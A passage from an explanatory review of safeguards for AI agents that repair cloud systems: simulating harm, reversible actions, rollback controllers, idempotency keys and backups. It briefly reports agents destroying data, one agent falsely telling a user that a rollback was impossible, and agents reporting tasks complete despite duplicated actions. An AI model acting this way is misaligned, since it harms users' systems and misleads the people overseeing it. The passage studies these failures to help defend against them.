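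3. It estimates the blast radius, B, by adding up the simulated harm to every service within three links of the target. Each service counts in proportion to its traffic and to how much of the minute it spends badly slowed or returning errors.
4. It calculates a rollback confidence for each repair. If the result is at least 0.6, GuardedAct carries out the repair. Otherwise a person reviews it.

The formula for the last step is

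RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r),

where r is the reversibility score and B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs considered for that incident. A restart with the largest blast radius scores 0.10 and goes to a person.

The formula has two weaknesses. A configuration rollback never scores below 0.90, so it always passes, however much harm the simulation predicts. Also, because B_max comes from the same incident, a repair is judged only against the worst alternative. A restart passes if its blast radius is less than about 44% of the largest, even when every option would do serious damage.

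Cai and colleagues injected five types of fault into a demonstration social network, 100 times each.

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Rollbacks that worked | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 62% | 0% |
| Model limited to the five repair types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 70% | 0% |
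| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 35% |

Limiting the model to five types of repair accounts for more than half of the reduction in harm, before any simulation. Some of the rest may come from referrals to people, since GuardedAct referred 35% of its actions and the other methods referred none. Cai and colleagues do not explain how they scored an incident after a referral. Recovery took an average of 61 seconds, including about 8 for the simulation, which is less time than an engineer would normally need to read and approve a change.

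A sandbox can also miss harm. GuardedAct replays past measurements, so it cannot reproduce everything in a live system, and it treats its map of service dependencies as complete. If the diagnosis names the wrong service, a harmless-looking repair to that service can go ahead automatically. Lost data would be especially hard to detect, because the stand-in programs imitate response times and errors but hold none of the company's records. GuardedAct avoids that problem only because deletion is not one of its five repairs.

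Gradual rollout tests a change on the live system instead. Engineers apply it to a small share of servers or customers, watch the results and then widen it. Cloudflare's clean-up job would probably have done far less damage in February if it had paused after withdrawing ten blocks of addresses, instead of continuing to about 1,100. But a gradual rollout still exposes some customers to a bad change. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) call such methods approximate and reactive because they reveal only what has already gone wrong. Odmark and colleagues would prefer an agent to try a fix on several copies of the system at once before it touches production. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) similarly argues, as a goal for future systems, that outside services should offer cheap private copies for this purpose.

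### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stratus, an agent that may make only changes it can reverse. It rejects destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Clark and colleagues later tested Stratus in SREGym.

Stratus judges each repair by a severity score,

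μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w set how much each counts. It records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands and calculates the score again. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, an undo agent reverses them, starting with the newest.

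In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so Stratus keeps the change. In another, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 30, so Stratus restores the old version and severity returns to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting level, but only at the moments between repairs. Customers would still experience the temporary rise to 30. The proof also assumes that each reversal is exact and that nothing else changes the system during the repair.

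With GPT-4o, Stratus repaired 9 of 13 faults in AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the next best agent. In ITBench it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. Eight of the ITBench repairs relied on restarts that removed the injected fault, and Chen and colleagues concede that restarts may not work on real faults.

In a further test on the 13 AIOpsLab faults, Stratus repaired 2 with a single attempt, 3 when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt, and 9 when it could undo the failed attempt before retrying. The sample is small and the model is old, but the gap between 3 and 9 suggests that a failed repair often leaves a system harder to fix. The test does not measure how accurately Stratus restored the earlier state.

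Odmark and colleagues describe a similar controller for Kubernetes. It takes a snapshot before a change, monitors service quality for the next few seconds and restores the snapshot if quality falls. It covers only individual software deployments, configuration files and stored secrets. After two reversals in the same incident, it pauses the third attempt for a person to review. The paper's experiments test whether records of past incidents help the agent, so they don't show how well the reversals work.

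*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) presents another Kubernetes controller, which can add a copy of a service, give it more processing power, evict a program from a machine or restore an earlier software version. It monitors the result and can reverse the change automatically only for the first two actions. Even then, it checks whether the programs are ready to receive requests, not how quickly they answer. This gap is odd because the system is meant to fix slow responses, and a ready program can still be slow.

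Rollback mechanisms are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and that even fewer could reverse effects on outside systems.

### How a reversal can do harm

An automatic reversal can undo someone else's work. Suppose a controller records at 10:00 that a service has three copies, and an agent then raises the number to four. At 10:02 an engineer who expects a surge of customers raises it to ten. At 10:03 the surge begins and responses slow down. The controller attributes the slowdown to the agent's change and resets the service to the three copies it recorded, which removes the capacity the engineer added for the surge.

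A version check on the reversal would prevent this, and the controller could then call a person. Stratus instead uses a lock, which restricts only its own agents, not engineers or automatic scaling programs.

Undoing a repair may also leave some of its effects in place. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of a company that withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. In a cloud repair, restoring the old version of a service would not recall emails that the new version had sent. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back such outside effects until the whole change passes its checks. Once the system releases them, it can only compensate for them.

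Some harm appears only after the controller has stopped monitoring. A repaired service with a slow memory leak may run normally for hours. If the test results on V-17 were deleted, nobody might notice until the end of the month, and the loss would trigger no alert, break no service commitment and leave every machine healthy. A score like Stratus's would count the deletion as a success, although Stratus itself would not carry it out. Reversing a repair late also does more damage, because restoring yesterday's database discards today's orders.

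Without such machinery, agents are poor at undoing their own errors. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in tasks such as telephone support and online banking, then asked 12 models to continue from just after each error. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with repair guidance. Full recovery is a demanding measure because the model also had to finish the original task and, in the customer service tasks, tell the user about the error. On one set of tasks, models finished the original task in 84 runs but left the error in place in 40 of them, sometimes including a duplicate payment. *SecondChance* also proved that no available action could repair the damage from 15 of the 129 errors.

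An agent may be wrong about what it has done or whether it can be undone. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the change, it looked for files that were no longer there. In the Replit case, the agent told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the user tried one anyway and recovered the data.

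### When a command times out

Sometimes nobody knows whether there is anything to undo. Suppose an agent tells a cloud service to add two copies of a program. The service adds them, but the network loses the reply, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent repeats the command, the company ends up with four extra copies instead of two.

Some commands are safe to repeat. "Set the number of copies to five" has the same result whether it runs once or twice, a property called idempotence. Deletion is usually idempotent too, but a delayed repeat can delete a new resource that somebody has since created with the same name.

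For other commands, the agent can attach an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. The service stores the key, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result without repeating the action. The agent can instead check whether the first attempt worked before retrying, but *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows why this gives weaker protection. A check that finds no sign of the first attempt has three possible explanations, and the table shows how many times the action happens in each.

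| Agent's choice | The first attempt failed | It is still running | It worked, but the check read old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | Once | Once | Once |
| Retry with a different key | Once | Twice | Twice |
| Do not retry | Never | Once | Once |

A retry is justified only if the service uses the original idempotency key to avoid repeating the operation, or if the agent has proof that the first attempt has ended and changed nothing.

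Sah and colleagues tested what happens when a service's reply is lost after an action has taken effect. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of ordinary runs. When the reply was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Repeating the command duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. Adding idempotency keys lowered this only to 45.4%, because services honoured the keys for only three of the twelve operations tested.

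Stronger models do better when a check can show whether an action has already gone through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models through 25,930 episodes on simulated services, including one that deploys software. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56%. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74%, since no error had prompted the models to check.

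Li proves that an agent cannot tell a late request from a failed one by checking alone, unless it knows the longest time a request can take. When requests could take up to two hours, a rule that waited an hour before checking got the right result in 84% of episodes, and episodes took 50 minutes on average. When every service offered keys, agents got the right result in 92% of episodes, in about one minute.

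In a wider comparison of four models, offering keys cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. In the 432 cases where a late request was still on its way, retrying with the original key never caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. Without keys, agents rarely noticed the problem, and in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate they reported the task complete.

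The strongest models duplicated fewer actions on services that gave them no way to check whether an action had gone through (13%) than on comparable services that offered a check (28% to 31%). When they couldn't check, they usually escalated to a person. The available checks could miss a late request, and models that relied on them sometimes repeated the action.

The program around the model should create the key, just as it should record version numbers, because a model can choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt listed a second, invalid key as an "Alternative key string". When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right one in only 10. Two larger GPT-5.6 models always chose the right key.

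The program also has to store the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the current time interval. If the program recalculates the key after that interval ends, or if a second agent takes over the job, the key will change and the service will treat the retry as a new request.

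Undoing a repair is also risky when the agent doesn't know whether the repair took effect. If the command to add two copies never took effect and the agent compensates by removing two, the service ends up with two fewer copies than it started with. Trofimov and Novikov recommend finding out what happened before compensating, or using a tool that checks automatically. Restoring the recorded number of copies would also be safer than subtracting two.

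Few tools give agents enough information to test a repair first or undo it afterwards. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that agents can reach through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to software. Tools can be labelled as destructive or safe to repeat under MCP, but the standard has no complete way to describe how to find out the outcome of a call or reverse it.

### Delayed deletion and independent backups

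Delayed deletion gives the customer a set period to undo an otherwise irreversible deletion. The provider makes the storage volume unavailable at once but keeps its data until the period ends.

The delay before deleted data is permanently erased should be longer than its owner is likely to take to notice the loss. Railway's 48 hours would have been enough for PocketOS, whose customers noticed the next morning, but not for a volume that someone opens once a month. The agent's credentials must also not allow it to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted items, or a single mistaken clean-up could still remove everything.

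Delay can defeat the purpose of a repair. If the provider counts volumes awaiting deletion towards the company's storage limit, deleting V-17 will not get the test jobs running again, and an agent that notices this may look for a way to delete the volume immediately. Raising the limit for a few days would be safer.

Backups protect data for longer, but only if they are independent of what they protect. PocketOS lost its backups along with its volume. Vanlightly recommends secure, read-only backups and recovery systems that do not depend on the agent, because the confusion that led the agent to cause the damage may also spoil its repair. The backups could be kept in a separate cloud account for which the agent has no credentials. A snapshot that the agent takes just before a deletion is useful, but a later clean-up may remove it as unused if it stays in the same account.

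A backup restores only the data that existed when it was made. If a company copies its database every midnight and an agent deletes the database at 10:20 a.m., the latest backup lacks more than ten hours of orders. Engineers can recover those orders if they also have a log of every change, stored outside the agent's reach, and replay it up to the moment before the deletion. They should practise the whole procedure on a spare system, since a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete.
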